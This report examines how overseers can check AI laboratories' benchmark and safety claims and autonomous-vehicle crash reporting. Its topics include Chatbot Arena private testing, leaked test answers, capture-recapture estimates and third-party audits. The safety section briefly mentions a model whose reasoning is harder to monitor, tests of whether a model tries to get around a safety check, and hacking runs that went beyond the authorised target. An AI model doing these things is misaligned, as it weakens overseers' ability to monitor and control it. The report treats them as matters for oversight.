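| Average gain, in standard deviations | 0 | 0.56 | 1.16 | 1.54 | 2.00 | 2.25 |

If a model's true accuracy is 70%, its score on a 200-question test has a standard deviation of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 200), or 3.2 percentage points. Among 27 variants that all have this true accuracy, the best would score about 76.5% on average.

This is an upper estimate, because real variants are closely related and fail many of the same questions. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) calculate that 27 related variants can need the same correction as 5 to 19 independent ones, depending on how alike they are. Outsiders rarely know how many variants were tested or how similar they were, so Yang and Chen ask how many hidden variants there could be before a published lead stopped being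 statistically convincing. They examined 394 claims that one model beats the next on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking. In 391 of them, the lead was too small to be statistically convincing even if the laboratory had tested only one variant.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a website where anyone can type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. It turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, in which model *i* has a strength π*ᵢ* and beats model *j* with probability π*ᵢ* / (π*ᵢ* + π*ⱼ*). The scores work like chess ratings, so a model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of the time.

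*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) analysed two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers. It found that the Arena let some companies test many unnamed variants privately and publish a score only for the one they released. For January to March 2025, it identified 27 private variants from Meta and 10 from Google, but none from academic laboratories. The researchers were not neutral, since many of them work for Cohere, which competes with these companies and had asked the Arena why its own model appeared so rarely.

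To measure the benefit, the researchers submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model under different names. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

LMArena, the company that runs the Arena, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the gap between the identical copies was ordinary noise, because their error margins of about 20 points overlap. This is true, but it doesn't answer the criticism, since a provider that can publish the higher of two noisy scores benefits from the noise. LMArena also said that any provider could test several variants and that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024.

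The two sides disagree most about the size of the benefit. Singh and colleagues reported inconsistent simulation results, with a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. LMArena estimates a gain of 11 points from 50 variants after 3,000 votes. In its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, LMArena objects that the simulation mixes luck with real differences between variants.

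The arithmetic above supports LMArena on this point. For the best of 20 equal variants to gain 50 points, their scores would need a standard deviation of about 27 points. The error margins on the identical copies imply about 11 points, and LMArena's estimate implies about 5. Luck alone would therefore raise the top score among 27 equal variants by roughly 10 to 20 points, which is enough to pass several close rivals but not to put a weak model near the top.

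LMArena considers the rest of the gain legitimate, because a benchmark should help a company find its best model. This reasoning holds if the variant that wins the most votes is also the most useful one. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that such rankings measure how persuasive typical users find the answers, not how well a model does long tasks with real consequences.

**Access to data.** Companies can also collect the prompts that Arena users send to their models and use them in training. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, together received 29.7%. One reason is that the Arena showed some companies' models far more often. A single Google or OpenAI model appeared in up to 34% of a day's contests, while the start-up Reka never exceeded 3.3%. LMArena said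 it shows the best models more often to give users a better experience.

LMArena also objected that the paper put open models' share of the data at 8.8%, and said the true share was 40.9%. The 8.8% figure is close to the paper's estimate for fully open-source models alone, which is 8.9%. Adding open-weight models brings the paper's estimate to 38.6%, close to LMArena's own figure.

Singh and colleagues then trained three copies of a small model, with 0%, 30% and 70% of the training examples coming from the Arena. On 500 difficult Arena prompts, the copies beat one of Meta's small models 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of the time. On MMLU, a general knowledge test, they scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%. LMArena pointed out that an AI judge had graded the answers to the 500 prompts, so the experiment doesn't measure gains on the Arena itself. The experiment is still good evidence that training on Arena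 data can raise scores on Arena-style prompts without making a model better in general.

The Arena has since changed some of its rules, and as of April 2026 it marks a score as preliminary until the released model has collected enough new votes, according to its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*. This helps, but if half the votes behind a score come from private testing, about half the gain from luck remains. Companies can still test several variants and receive the results privately. Singh and colleagues had wanted the Arena to publish every score and set a public limit on variants, such as three at a time. In *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, Willison (2025) asked for the number of variants behind each top score and the scores of the unreleased ones.

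### Llama 4

Meta had tested its 27 variants shortly before it released Llama 4 in April 2025. Its announcement, which Willison reproduces, gave the Llama 4 Maverick model an Arena score of 1,417 but attributed the score to an "experimental chat version". That version ranked second. The version people could download ranked 32nd when the Arena tested it, according to Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

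Meta responded that it experimented with many variants. Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that no rule specifically forbade customised ones. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to voters. The Arena's current rules allow it to remove a model if the released version differs from the one it tested.

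Meta denied boosting its scores artificially. Its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, later told the *Financial Times* that the "results were fudged a little bit". Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'* reports that he said the team had used different models for different benchmarks to get better results. LeCun had held a senior post, but he wasn't a neutral witness, since he was leaving to found a company and was critical of Meta's AI work. Meta's own announcement confirms that it used a special version for the ranking, but the claim that it switched versions across benchmarks to raise its scores rests mainly on LeCun's account.

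Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* ranks the downloadable model 15th of the 101 models Epoch was tracking at the time, so the model was stronger than 32nd place suggests. Not every published score was misleading, either. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Meta reported 69.8% and Epoch measured 67%, a difference well within the margin of error.

### Leaked questions and interested testers

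A model can also do well because it saw the answers in training. OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by selecting 500 problems from a larger set of real software problems in public code. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI reported that its GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce original fixes or details of the task descriptions.

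OpenAI also had engineers examine 138 problems that one of its models often failed. They found serious faults in 82 of these (59.4%), mostly tests that rejected correct solutions or checked for features the task hadn't mentioned. Those 82 problems make up 16% of the full set, so a model that scores well above 84% has probably seen or guessed some of the hidden requirements. The best score at the time was 80.9%. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and advised other developers to do the same.

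Testing a model on new questions is a good way to check for leaked answers. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, and OpenAI wrote a new version using 20 flaws from the previous three months. Astra scored 100% on the original but 39% on the new version, and Sol fell from 78.5% to 5.5%. Leaked answers may not explain the whole drop, because the new tasks may be harder and OpenAI warns that some may be impossible.

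A tester that keeps its questions secret still has to send them to the laboratory's servers to test a model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that ARC Prize declined to run its private puzzles on Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic would have kept them for 30 days.

Many testers also take money from the laboratories they test. Five AI laboratories sponsor ARC Prize, which has appointed an academic panel to audit its work. *AI Evaluation Startup LMArena Valued at $1.7 Billion in New Funding Round* (Roof and Drew) lists OpenAI, Google, xAI and Microsoft among the Arena's customers. This money gives testers a reason to please laboratories, but it doesn't show that any tester changed a score. ARC Prize published the 62.7% that OpenAI's table left out. A laboratory has far more control over its internal tests, because it writes the questions, grades the answers and decides whether to publish.

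### What happened when outsiders reran the tests

Independent reruns of benchmarks suggest that laboratories rarely invent scores. Epoch AI compared eight developers' published results on GPQA Diamond with its own and found no statistically significant difference. OpenAI reported 85.7% for GPT-5, for example, and Epoch measured 84.5%. Six of the eight published scores were higher than Epoch's, but by no more than 2.8 points. However, Epoch's margins of error were wide enough that the comparison could have missed inflation of four to six points in any one model's score.

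Larger gaps usually come from different test settings or model versions. OpenAI announced that its o3 model could score over 25% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. BusinessGhana reports that Epoch measured about 10% for the released model. OpenAI had used more computing power and, according to Dataconomy, a different version from the one it later sold. OpenAI had also published a lower figure that matched Epoch's, but a customer who relied on the 25% figure would have expected too much.

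Refusals became a bigger problem in 2026, when Anthropic's filters stopped Claude Fable 5 from answering many questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Testers could have a weaker model answer instead. On GPQA Diamond, the testing company Vals AI measured 93.18% with the substitute and 55.56% when it counted each refusal as a failure. The first figure credits Fable 5 with another model's answers, while the second treats every blocked question as one Fable 5 couldn't answer correctly. On Vals AI's overall index, the two methods gave nearly the same score (75.14% against 74.92%).

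Artificial Analysis, another testing company, found less progress in Astra than OpenAI's headline results suggested. On its index of general ability, Astra scored 61.2, compared with 60.9 for Sol and 65.7 for Claude Fable 5.1. OpenAI did include these figures in its own table. First place on such rankings may mean little. On one of Artificial Analysis' tests of professional work, the top three models in autumn 2026 scored 1,866, 1,857 and 1,856, each with a margin of error of about 26 points.

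Laboratories sometimes change scores after publishing them. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the Astra page from its first hours online. The hallucination rate listed for Astra changed from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2%. Fable 5.1's listed score on the hardest FrontierMath problems fell from 87.8% to 78%, then rose to 83%. OpenAI's page later showed 87.8% again. OpenAI said that most evaluations vary by a few points and that it had made corrections to give its best estimates.

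As with revised crash reports, the direction of the changes is informative. Several made Astra look better beside its rivals, but two Anthropic scores on a health test went up, and a correction to Sol's score made Astra's improvement look smaller. OpenAI also later reversed some of the changes that favoured Astra. Errors made in a hurry could explain this mixed pattern. A dated list of corrections with reasons, which a researcher at the AI company Snorkel suggested to Forlini, would have made the changes easier to judge.

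### Safety results in release documents

Selective reporting matters most for safety tests, because an overseer may rely on the tests a model passed and never hear of one it failed. OpenAI's Astra page has six rows of alignment results, which cover whether the model stays within its instructions and avoids harm. No other model beats Astra in any of them, but only one row includes a rival company's model, while all six rows of coding results do. OpenAI may not have run its safety tests on those models. Even so, readers can't tell from the page whether Astra is unusually safe or only safer than Sol.

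OpenAI did disclose one unfavourable safety result, which was that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than Sol's. This matters because overseers read that reasoning for signs of misconduct. The page explains the result in its text and refers readers to the system card, a longer technical document. The alignment table has no row for it, so anyone who copies only the table will miss it.

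The system card doesn't always supply what the table lacks. Two Stanford researchers told Forlini that it doesn't give the number of items in OpenAI's hallucination test. The test's name is also easy to misread, because the test appears to measure how often the model makes false claims about its own capabilities. That rate fell from 12.2% for Sol to 4.2% for Astra. On Artificial Analysis' knowledge test, the hallucination rate fell from 92% to 51%, according to TNW. Both tests show an improvement, but a hospital would be badly mistaken to read 4.2% as the share of medical answers that are false.

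A failure rate of zero needs the same caution as a fleet with no crashes. In OpenAI's test of whether a model tries to get around a safety check, Astra's rate was 0.00% and Sol's was 0.29%. A rate of 0.29% requires at least about 340 trials, with one failure. If Astra also had 340 trials, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.9% for its true rate, three times Sol's measured rate. A model with Sol's measured rate would have a 37% chance of passing all 340. OpenAI may have run thousands of trials, which would make the result much stronger, but readers can't tell without the number of trials. Luck is a much less likely explanation for another result, in which the share of runs that went beyond the authorised target of a hacking task fell from 48.2% to 0.0%.

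According to a note on the page, scores are "the maximum at any effort". For a test where lower scores are better, "maximum" could mean the model's best result or its worst. An overseer should ask for the results at every effort level.

**Dangerous abilities.** On tests of hacking or weapons knowledge, a laboratory may benefit from a low score, because a high one can oblige it to add expensive safeguards. The overseer should look for settings that lower the model's score, such as a single attempt, low effort or a basic harness. A determined attacker would try more than once, so Astra's 99.2% on SRE-Bench within four attempts is more relevant than its 88.0% on the first. OpenAI tested Astra's hacking without production safeguards and, on one test, without the usual time limit, which is the right approach for measuring a dangerous ability. An overseer also needs results with safeguards, to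 judge what ordinary users can get the model to do.

An overseer can find missing tests by comparing a model's release document with the previous model's. The laboratory may have had a good reason to drop a test, as with SWE-bench Verified, but it should be able to explain why. The overseer should also ask for a list of every safety test the laboratory ran on the model, including those it didn't publish. Confirming that the list is complete would take an audit.

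### Applying the earlier checks to benchmarks

Even a fair benchmark score can't show how often a model causes harm in use. A 4.2% failure rate on chosen prompts can't be converted into failures per million conversations, because users ask different questions and may act on the answers. To estimate the rate of harm, an overseer needs to know how many incidents occurred in actual use and how many conversations took place.

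Several checks on field data also apply to benchmark results. As with crash rates, a comparison should use the same definitions and settings for both sides. Refused questions resemble the early sepsis cases that researchers left out of their study, so a reader should see the score with and without the refused questions. Saved copies of a release page can reveal revisions, as they can for NHTSA's files.

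Missing benchmark results are harder to check for than missing crash reports, because a crash may leave a police report or a witness, while a private model variant that scored badly may leave no record outside the laboratory and the company that ran the test. But an outsider can repeat a benchmark as long as the laboratory still offers the same model. An overseer should therefore record the exact model version, test harness and effort level with every score, and rerun the important tests before the laboratory withdraws that version.

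## Estimating what is missing from independent sources

An overseer can check an operator's list of incidents against a list that somebody else made. Any incident that appears only on the other list is one the operator missed or left out. The overseer can also use the overlap between the lists to estimate how many incidents are on neither.

### Records the operator does not control

| Record | Who makes it | What it tends to miss |
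|---|---|---|
| Police reports | Officers who attend a crash | Minor crashes, and whether a driving system was on |
| Hospital records | Staff who treat the injured | Crashes without injuries, and which company's car was involved |
| Insurance claims | People who want compensation | Cheap repairs, and claims the operator settles itself |
| Consumer complaints | Owners, passengers and bystanders | Faults that people don't notice or don't attribute to the system |
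| Press reports | Journalists | Most events without a death or a video |
| Court evidence | Opposing parties with legal powers to demand records | Cases that settle privately |
| Staff testimony | Current and former employees | How often something happened |

In the invented bicycle crash, the hospital knew about the broken wrist but the operator didn't. Finding such cases requires linking the hospital's records to the operator's, and privacy rules may limit who can do that. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), a study of harm to pregnant women in police crash narratives, cites work by road-safety researchers who already link police crash reports to ambulance and trauma records. For clinical AI, the independent records could be laboratory results or final diagnoses.

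Court evidence and testimony rarely provide a list of incidents, but they can reveal kinds of failure that no list includes. For example, former Tesla employees told Reuters about last-second takeovers that did not end in crashes.

### Estimating a total from two lists

Suppose a robotaxi operator reports 80 crashes in a city over a year. The police record 50 crashes involving its cars, and 40 crashes are on both lists. The operator therefore reported 40 of the 50 crashes that the police knew about, or 80%. If it was equally good at reporting the crashes the police never saw, its 80 reports are 80% of the total, and there were about 100 crashes. As a formula:

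total ≈ (operator's list × police list) / overlap = (80 × 50) / 40 = 100

About 20 crashes are therefore missing from the operator's list. Ten of them are in the police files, so the overseer can ask about each one. The other ten are on neither list, and their number is only an estimate.

Because chance affects how much the lists overlap, the estimated total has a standard deviation of about five for lists of this size. That gives a 95% range of roughly 90 to 110 crashes, or 10 to 30 missing reports, so an overseer shouldn't accuse an operator of hiding exactly 20.

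Epidemiologists call this method capture-recapture and use it to estimate how many cases of a disease their registers miss. It works only if both lists cover the same place, period and kind of event. A police file may include crashes that the operator had no duty to report, which the overseer has to remove first. The method also assumes that being on one list doesn't make a crash more or less likely to be on the other.

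### Why the estimate is usually too low

The police and the operator are both likely to hear about a crash that puts someone in hospital, but both may miss one that only scrapes a bumper. The police list is then mostly severe crashes, which the operator reports well, so the operator's 80% reporting rate doesn't apply to milder ones.

The invented figures below produce the same three totals as before, but the true number of crashes is 180:

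| | True number | Operator's list | Police list | On both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe crashes | 40 | 40 | 36 | 36 |
| Mild crashes | 140 | 40 | 14 | 4 |
| All crashes | 180 | 80 | 50 | 40 |

The operator has missed 100 crashes, five times the estimate. An overseer can correct this by applying the formula to each severity group separately. This gives 40 × 36 / 36 = 40 severe crashes and 40 × 14 / 4 = 140 mild ones. The correction is fragile, however, because the figure for mild crashes depends on only four matches and would be 187 with three.

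The estimate also comes out too low when one list supplies crashes to the other. Under the General Order, a company may learn of a crash from the police or the news, which automatically puts the crash on both lists. Suppose the operator learned of ten of the 40 shared crashes only from the police. Without those ten, the formula gives 70 × 50 / 30, or about 117 crashes, of which 37 are missing from the operator's 80 reports. The General Order files record the source of each report, so an analyst can make this adjustment.

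Failed matches, by contrast, inflate the estimate. If the analyst overlooks five true matches, the overlap falls to 35 and the estimated total rises to 114. Matching can be hard because NHTSA's public files give only the month of a crash, and two minor collisions in the same city can look alike. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) points out that several General Order reports may describe one incident, so an analyst should merge these before counting.

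### What published comparisons have found

Press reports are a poor guide to trends. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 75 autonomous-vehicle incidents from the AI Incident Database, which collects press accounts, with the collision reports that California requires from companies testing such vehicles. The 75 incidents ran from July 2014 to February 2025, with none in 57% of the months. The correlation between the two series was 0.123, where 1 would mean that they moved together perfectly and 0 that they had no linear relationship.

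Abraham and colleagues treat the California reports as the truth, but the companies write those reports themselves. The comparison therefore provides much evidence about press coverage but very little about whether the companies left crashes out. Press reports are more useful individually. For example, NHTSA asked Tesla about a fatal crash after reading about it in the news.

Police and crash databases also have large gaps, especially for mild crashes. *Method for recovering data on unreported low-severity crashes* (Morando, 2025) estimated that about 77% of rear-end crashes with only property damage go unreported. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, a figure Waymo uses to adjust its human baseline. The two figures cover different kinds of crash, but they fit the expectation that severe events are much more likely to be recorded.

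Morando had no second list of crashes to compare with the first, and instead assumed that crashes become steadily rarer as the change in speed on impact increases, and that crashes with a larger change are more likely to be reported. Morando then fitted curves for both patterns to the recorded crashes, and checked the procedure on simulated data, where the right answer was known. For real crashes, the result depends on the curve assumed for mild crashes, where there are the fewest records to test it.

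Other studies use both kinds of record to compare safety. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares General Order reports on automated driving systems with NHTSA's national sample of police-reported crashes. It also cites a 2024 study by Di Lillo and colleagues that used insurance claims to compare Waymo with human drivers. Claims are useful here because an injured person has a financial reason to file one. But comparing rates can't reveal an unreported crash. To find one, an overseer would need individual claims matched to General Order report numbers, and an operator that insures itself may hold those claims too.

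Each company needs its own two-list estimate because manufacturers differ in how well they record and transmit crash data. *Exploratory analysis of injury severity under different levels of driving automation* (2023) also notes these differences.

### Looking for cases just below a reporting threshold

When operators must report a crash only if the damage reaches a fixed amount, they can avoid reporting it by estimating slightly less. The General Order's $1,000 threshold usually matters only when another vehicle hit the robotaxi. Crashes in which the robotaxi hit something are therefore a good comparison group, because the operator usually has to report them even if its damage estimate is low.

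In this invented example, an overseer has sorted an operator's internal damage estimates into bands:

| Estimated damage | Another vehicle hit the robotaxi | The robotaxi hit something |
|---|---|---|
| $700–799 | 30 | 21 |
| $800–899 | 27 | 19 |
| $900–999 | 47 | 18 |
| $1,000–1,099 | 6 | 16 |
| $1,100–1,199 | 21 | 15 |

The right-hand column falls smoothly. Judging by the neighbouring bands, the middle column should have about 25 crashes just below $1,000 and 23 just above. It has 22 more than expected below and 17 fewer above, so the operator may have moved roughly 20 crashes under the threshold. Chance alone would very rarely produce an excess that large.

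An excess below $1,000 can have innocent causes, such as estimators who like to write "$950" or a repair shop with a standard price for a bumper. These should affect both columns, which is why the comparison group matters. Later repair bills are a further check. If crashes estimated at $950 usually cost $1,600 to repair, while other estimates prove accurate, the operator should explain the difference.

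This test requires the operator's internal log, because crashes below the threshold never reach NHTSA's public files. The same test works for time limits. An overseer could check, for example, whether unusually many crashes happened just after Tesla's five-second window for Full Self-Driving closed.

### Looking for sudden changes in a count

Driving rarely becomes much safer overnight, so a sudden shift in reported incidents may come from a change to a reporting rule or detection program. An overseer should mark the date of every such change on a chart of monthly incidents and look for jumps at those dates.

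Some sudden changes in crash counts have a legitimate cause, such as a change in reporting rules. When NHTSA dropped Level 2 tow-away crashes from the General Order in June 2025, that should have lowered total counts but not counts of crashes with airbag deployments. If one company's airbag reports had also fallen that month while its rivals' stayed level, NHTSA would have had good reason to ask why.

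Police records help to distinguish safer driving from weaker detection. Suppose an operator changes the software that finds crashes in its data, and its quarterly reports fall by half:

| | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's reports | 40 | 20 |
| Police reports | 25 | 24 |
| On both lists | 20 | 10 |
| Share of police-reported crashes that the operator reported | 80% | 42% |
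| Estimated total | 50 | 48 |

The cars are about as safe as before, and the operator now misses more of their crashes. If the police count and the overlap had also halved, safer driving would have been the better explanation, assuming the cars drove just as far and the police hadn't changed their own practice.

A software update may coincide with other changes, such as winter weather or a move into a new city. A jump is more convincing evidence that the update caused it if it appears in every city on the date the operator installed the update there, and even more convincing if it reverses when the operator withdraws the update.

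### The crash data in the Florida Autopilot lawsuit

Lawsuits can produce much more detail about a single crash than a regulator usually sees. When a Tesla crashes, it sends data to the company showing whether Autopilot was on and how the driver used the wheel and brakes. According to Koopman, in Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla's Liability in Crash Case* (2025), plaintiffs commonly obtain these records. In one Florida case, however, it took the plaintiffs years to get the most important part.

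On 25 April 2019 in Key Largo, George McGee's Tesla Model S went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour with Autopilot engaged while he reached for a dropped phone. It hit a parked car, killed Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. After such a crash, a Tesla normally sends the company a "snapshot" of data, which Tesla can turn into a video of what the software detected.

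The plaintiffs asked for the data in May 2023. Tesla found forward-camera video and diagnostic logs but no snapshot, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025). Tesla concluded that the car had never sent one, and in May 2024 it told the court it had no more log data to hand over.

The Florida Highway Patrol still had the car's computers, and the plaintiffs obtained them in August 2024. Thadani and Siddiqui describe in *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash* how a hacker known as greentheonly searched a copy of the Autopilot computer's contents. Within minutes he found the snapshot data, which the car had marked for deletion, and a confirmation that Tesla's servers had received the snapshot moments after the crash. Tesla then admitted it had the data all along.

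Tesla had earlier proposed switching on the Autopilot computer to see what it held. The hacker objected, because starting it could trigger a software update and overwrite the evidence. He and the plaintiffs' lawyers worked from a forensic copy instead.

Tesla says it searched its index for the snapshot under the car's identification numbers, found nothing and honestly believed the data had never arrived. Its lawyer, Joel Smith, told Thadani and Siddiqui that the company had been "clumsy" but had done nothing improper. He told the jury that the data helped Tesla's case, so the company would never have thought of hiding it.

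The reconstructed video shows the software detecting a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian about 116 feet away. At 62 miles an hour, the car would cover those distances in 1.9 and 1.3 seconds. Tesla used the data to argue that an attentive driver would have had time to react, and the plaintiffs used it to argue that the system had failed to warn McGee that the road was ending.

Some evidence suggests that Tesla concealed the crash data. About two months after the crash, a police investigator took the car's computers to a Tesla service centre, where a technician told him the data were corrupted. The technician later said he had never switched on the Autopilot computer. Tesla withdrew that statement after finding evidence that the computer had transmitted data during the visit. Techdirt's *Elon Says Teslas Drive Themselves* (2025) also quotes the investigator's testimony that a Tesla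 lawyer offered to tell him what to write in his request for data. The company sent him call logs and an owner's manual, but not the snapshot.

Testimony from a software engineer and manager on the Autopilot team indicated that someone at Tesla had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" the copy in the company's central database. In a post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) replied that the plaintiffs' own experts had confirmed that nobody had deleted or corrupted the relevant data. These accounts may be compatible if someone removed one copy or an index entry while the files survived elsewhere on the servers, but the judge's order doesn't establish that this happened.

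In April 2025, before the trial, Judge Beth Bloom called Tesla's failure to find the data "negligent" and ordered the company to pay the plaintiffs' related costs. But she was not persuaded that Tesla had deliberately withheld or tried to destroy evidence, so she refused to punish the company by deciding the case against it. Techdirt's claim that Tesla systematically withheld evidence goes further than her findings.

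In August 2025 the jury held Tesla 33% responsible. Tesla's share of the compensation was $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages (Michigan Public, 2025). Tesla argues that a pre-trial agreement caps the total at $172 million, which the plaintiffs dispute. It also argues that jurors should not have heard about its handling of the data, because Judge Bloom had ruled the subject irrelevant to punitive damages. Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026).

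Tesla has appealed to the federal Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit. In July 2026, business groups led by the US Chamber of Commerce filed a brief supporting Tesla, as did the attorneys general of three states, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending, and as far as public records show, the court has not ruled.

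### Why a gap does not prove intent

In the Key Largo case, the plaintiffs had direct proof of a gap, because Tesla's servers had confirmed receiving a file that Tesla said it didn't have. Even so, the judge didn't find that Tesla had hidden the file on purpose. An estimate that 20 crashes are missing is much weaker evidence of intent, because a broken antenna, a bad search and a deliberate omission would all produce the same number.

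Bloom's ruling doesn't prove that Tesla acted innocently either. The plaintiffs sought the harshest available penalties, and she noted that the standard of proof for bad faith was exceptionally high. On the evidence scale used for other accusations, Tesla's possession of the data is admitted, while deliberate concealment remains an allegation that a court considered and didn't accept.

A judge in a different Florida lawsuit against Tesla came closer to finding intent. Tesla's testing protocols required staff to write "test incident reports", but its lawyers said in June 2025 that they had not located any. Judge Michael Robinson of the state court issued his order that October (CleanTechnica, 2025). As quoted by Electrek, he called the claim "not credible" and wrote that it "appears to have been a willful and/or intentional misrepresentation". The protocols made the difference because a company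 can't easily explain having no trace of reports that its own rules required.

Cases that reach a verdict are also a poor sample of crashes. By the time of the Key Largo verdict, Tesla had won two lawsuits over alleged design flaws and settled at least four others before trial, according to Thadani and Siddiqui. Benavides Leon's sister and Angulo said they had turned down a confidential settlement. If they had accepted, the public might never have learned about the snapshot. Recovering data without the company's help is also getting harder. The hacker told Thadani and Siddiqui that Tesla has tightened its controls and that he couldn't extract the data from a similar crash today.

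If an overseer finds ten crashes in police files that an operator never reported, it should send the operator the list. For each crash, the operator should state when its servers first received any data, how it searched for that data, and who decided not to report the crash. If the operator says it has no data, the overseer should ask for its log of incoming transmissions and check the car's record of what it sent.

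## Setting up independent audits and direct access to data

Police files and hospital records are kept for other purposes, so they cover only part of what an overseer needs to check. An audit creates an independent record specifically for oversight. Its trustworthiness depends on who picks the auditor, who pays, what raw data the auditor sees, whether anyone rechecks the work, and what is published.

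The best test of these choices comes from pollution control, where researchers could compare auditors' reports with actual chimney emissions.

### The pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting factories to submit a yearly audit of their emissions. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year and sent readings to the state's pollution board. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certificate for inaccurate reports. But factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper one at a textile factory cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors can't have taken all the measurements.

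Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the board's help. Of 473 factories, 233 chosen at random joined the new system for two years and 240 kept the old one. The new system had four parts:

1. The researchers picked each factory's auditor at random, and the factory had to accept the choice.
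2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900), enough to cover the measurements and a small profit.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges rechecked a random 20% of the readings. They arrived unannounced, typically ten days after the auditor, and measured the same pollutants in the same places.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the rechecks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

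Late in the second year, the researchers also sent the recheckers to factories under the old system. Auditors had reported that 93% of these factories met the legal limit for fine particles in the air, but the rechecks found 59% above it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell in a narrow band just under the limit, compared with 19% of the rechecks. Damage estimates would cluster in the same way if an operator valued dented bumpers at $950 to stay under a $1,000 reporting threshold.

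Across all pollutants, 29% of the readings under the old system falsely showed a factory to be within the limit. The new system cut such false readings by about 80%. Some remained, since 39% of its particle readings fell just under the limit, compared with 14% of the rechecks. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution at the factories they couldn't choose, so the improvement can't have come from honest firms joining the new system while dishonest ones stayed out.

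Factories in the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower than those of the other factories. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of the effect. Capping the top 1% of readings shrinks the reduction to 0.11 standard deviations, although the researchers give good reasons to think those readings were real.

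The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the dirtiest factories made most of the cuts in pollution. Those factories were also the most likely to face severe penalties. The board threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was below one and a half times the limit.

The researchers introduced the reforms as a package, so nobody can say how much each part contributed, but there are two clues. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy. Auditors whose work had recently been rechecked became more accurate even at factories under the old system, perhaps because they realised they could be rechecked there too.

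### How far the results carry over to AI

In Gujarat the particle limit was 150 milligrams per cubic metre, and two teams with the same equipment could measure the same chimney. Some questions about AI are nearly as clear, such as whether a company's servers received data on a crash it never reported, how many miles its fleet drove, or how many patients in a set of 500 records had sepsis under a written definition. Two competent auditors should give much the same answer, so an overseer could recheck a sample and pay auditors for accuracy.

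There is no agreed limit for judging whether a laboratory's safeguards against misuse are good enough. If a second team of auditors disagrees with the first, the first may have been too lenient or may have weighed the evidence differently. Paying auditors for agreement would then encourage them to guess what the other team will write. An overseer could still assign auditors at random and pay them centrally for these judgements, but should tie pay to accuracy only on matters of fact.

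Timing is also harder for AI audits than for pollution audits, because within ten days a developer may have replaced the model or an operator may have deleted the video. The auditor has to secure the exact model version and the original logs at the start. Even in Gujarat, factories knew when the auditor was coming and could run their filters that day. An AI company that knows which week of logs an auditor will read has a similar opportunity.

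Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the trial, probably far more than could competently examine a leading AI laboratory. But choosing the auditor at random from even four firms would stop a developer from picking the most lenient one. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year when understanding a client takes a lot of work.

The effect on emissions is the least certain to carry over to AI, because it depended on the board's willingness to punish. In the year before the trial, the board cut off utilities to about one factory in ten. An AI regulator that rarely acts on audits might get more honest data without making systems safer. Even in Gujarat, about 30% of the factories in the trial submitted no audit in a given year, and the new system didn't change that.

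### Why NHTSA declined verification and mileage reports

In May 2026, NHTSA explained why it was leaving crash reports unverified. Commenters had suggested real-time checks by third parties and "cryptographic audit ledgers", which make later changes to a record detectable. The agency replied that new hardware or software requirements did not belong in a notice about paperwork. That is a fair answer to those proposals, but it doesn't rule out verification in the permanent reporting rule the agency is planning.

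NHTSA also argued that verification would delay reports, which it wants to receive while the evidence is fresh. This is a good objection to checking a report before the company files it, but it doesn't apply to rechecking a random sample afterwards, as in Gujarat.

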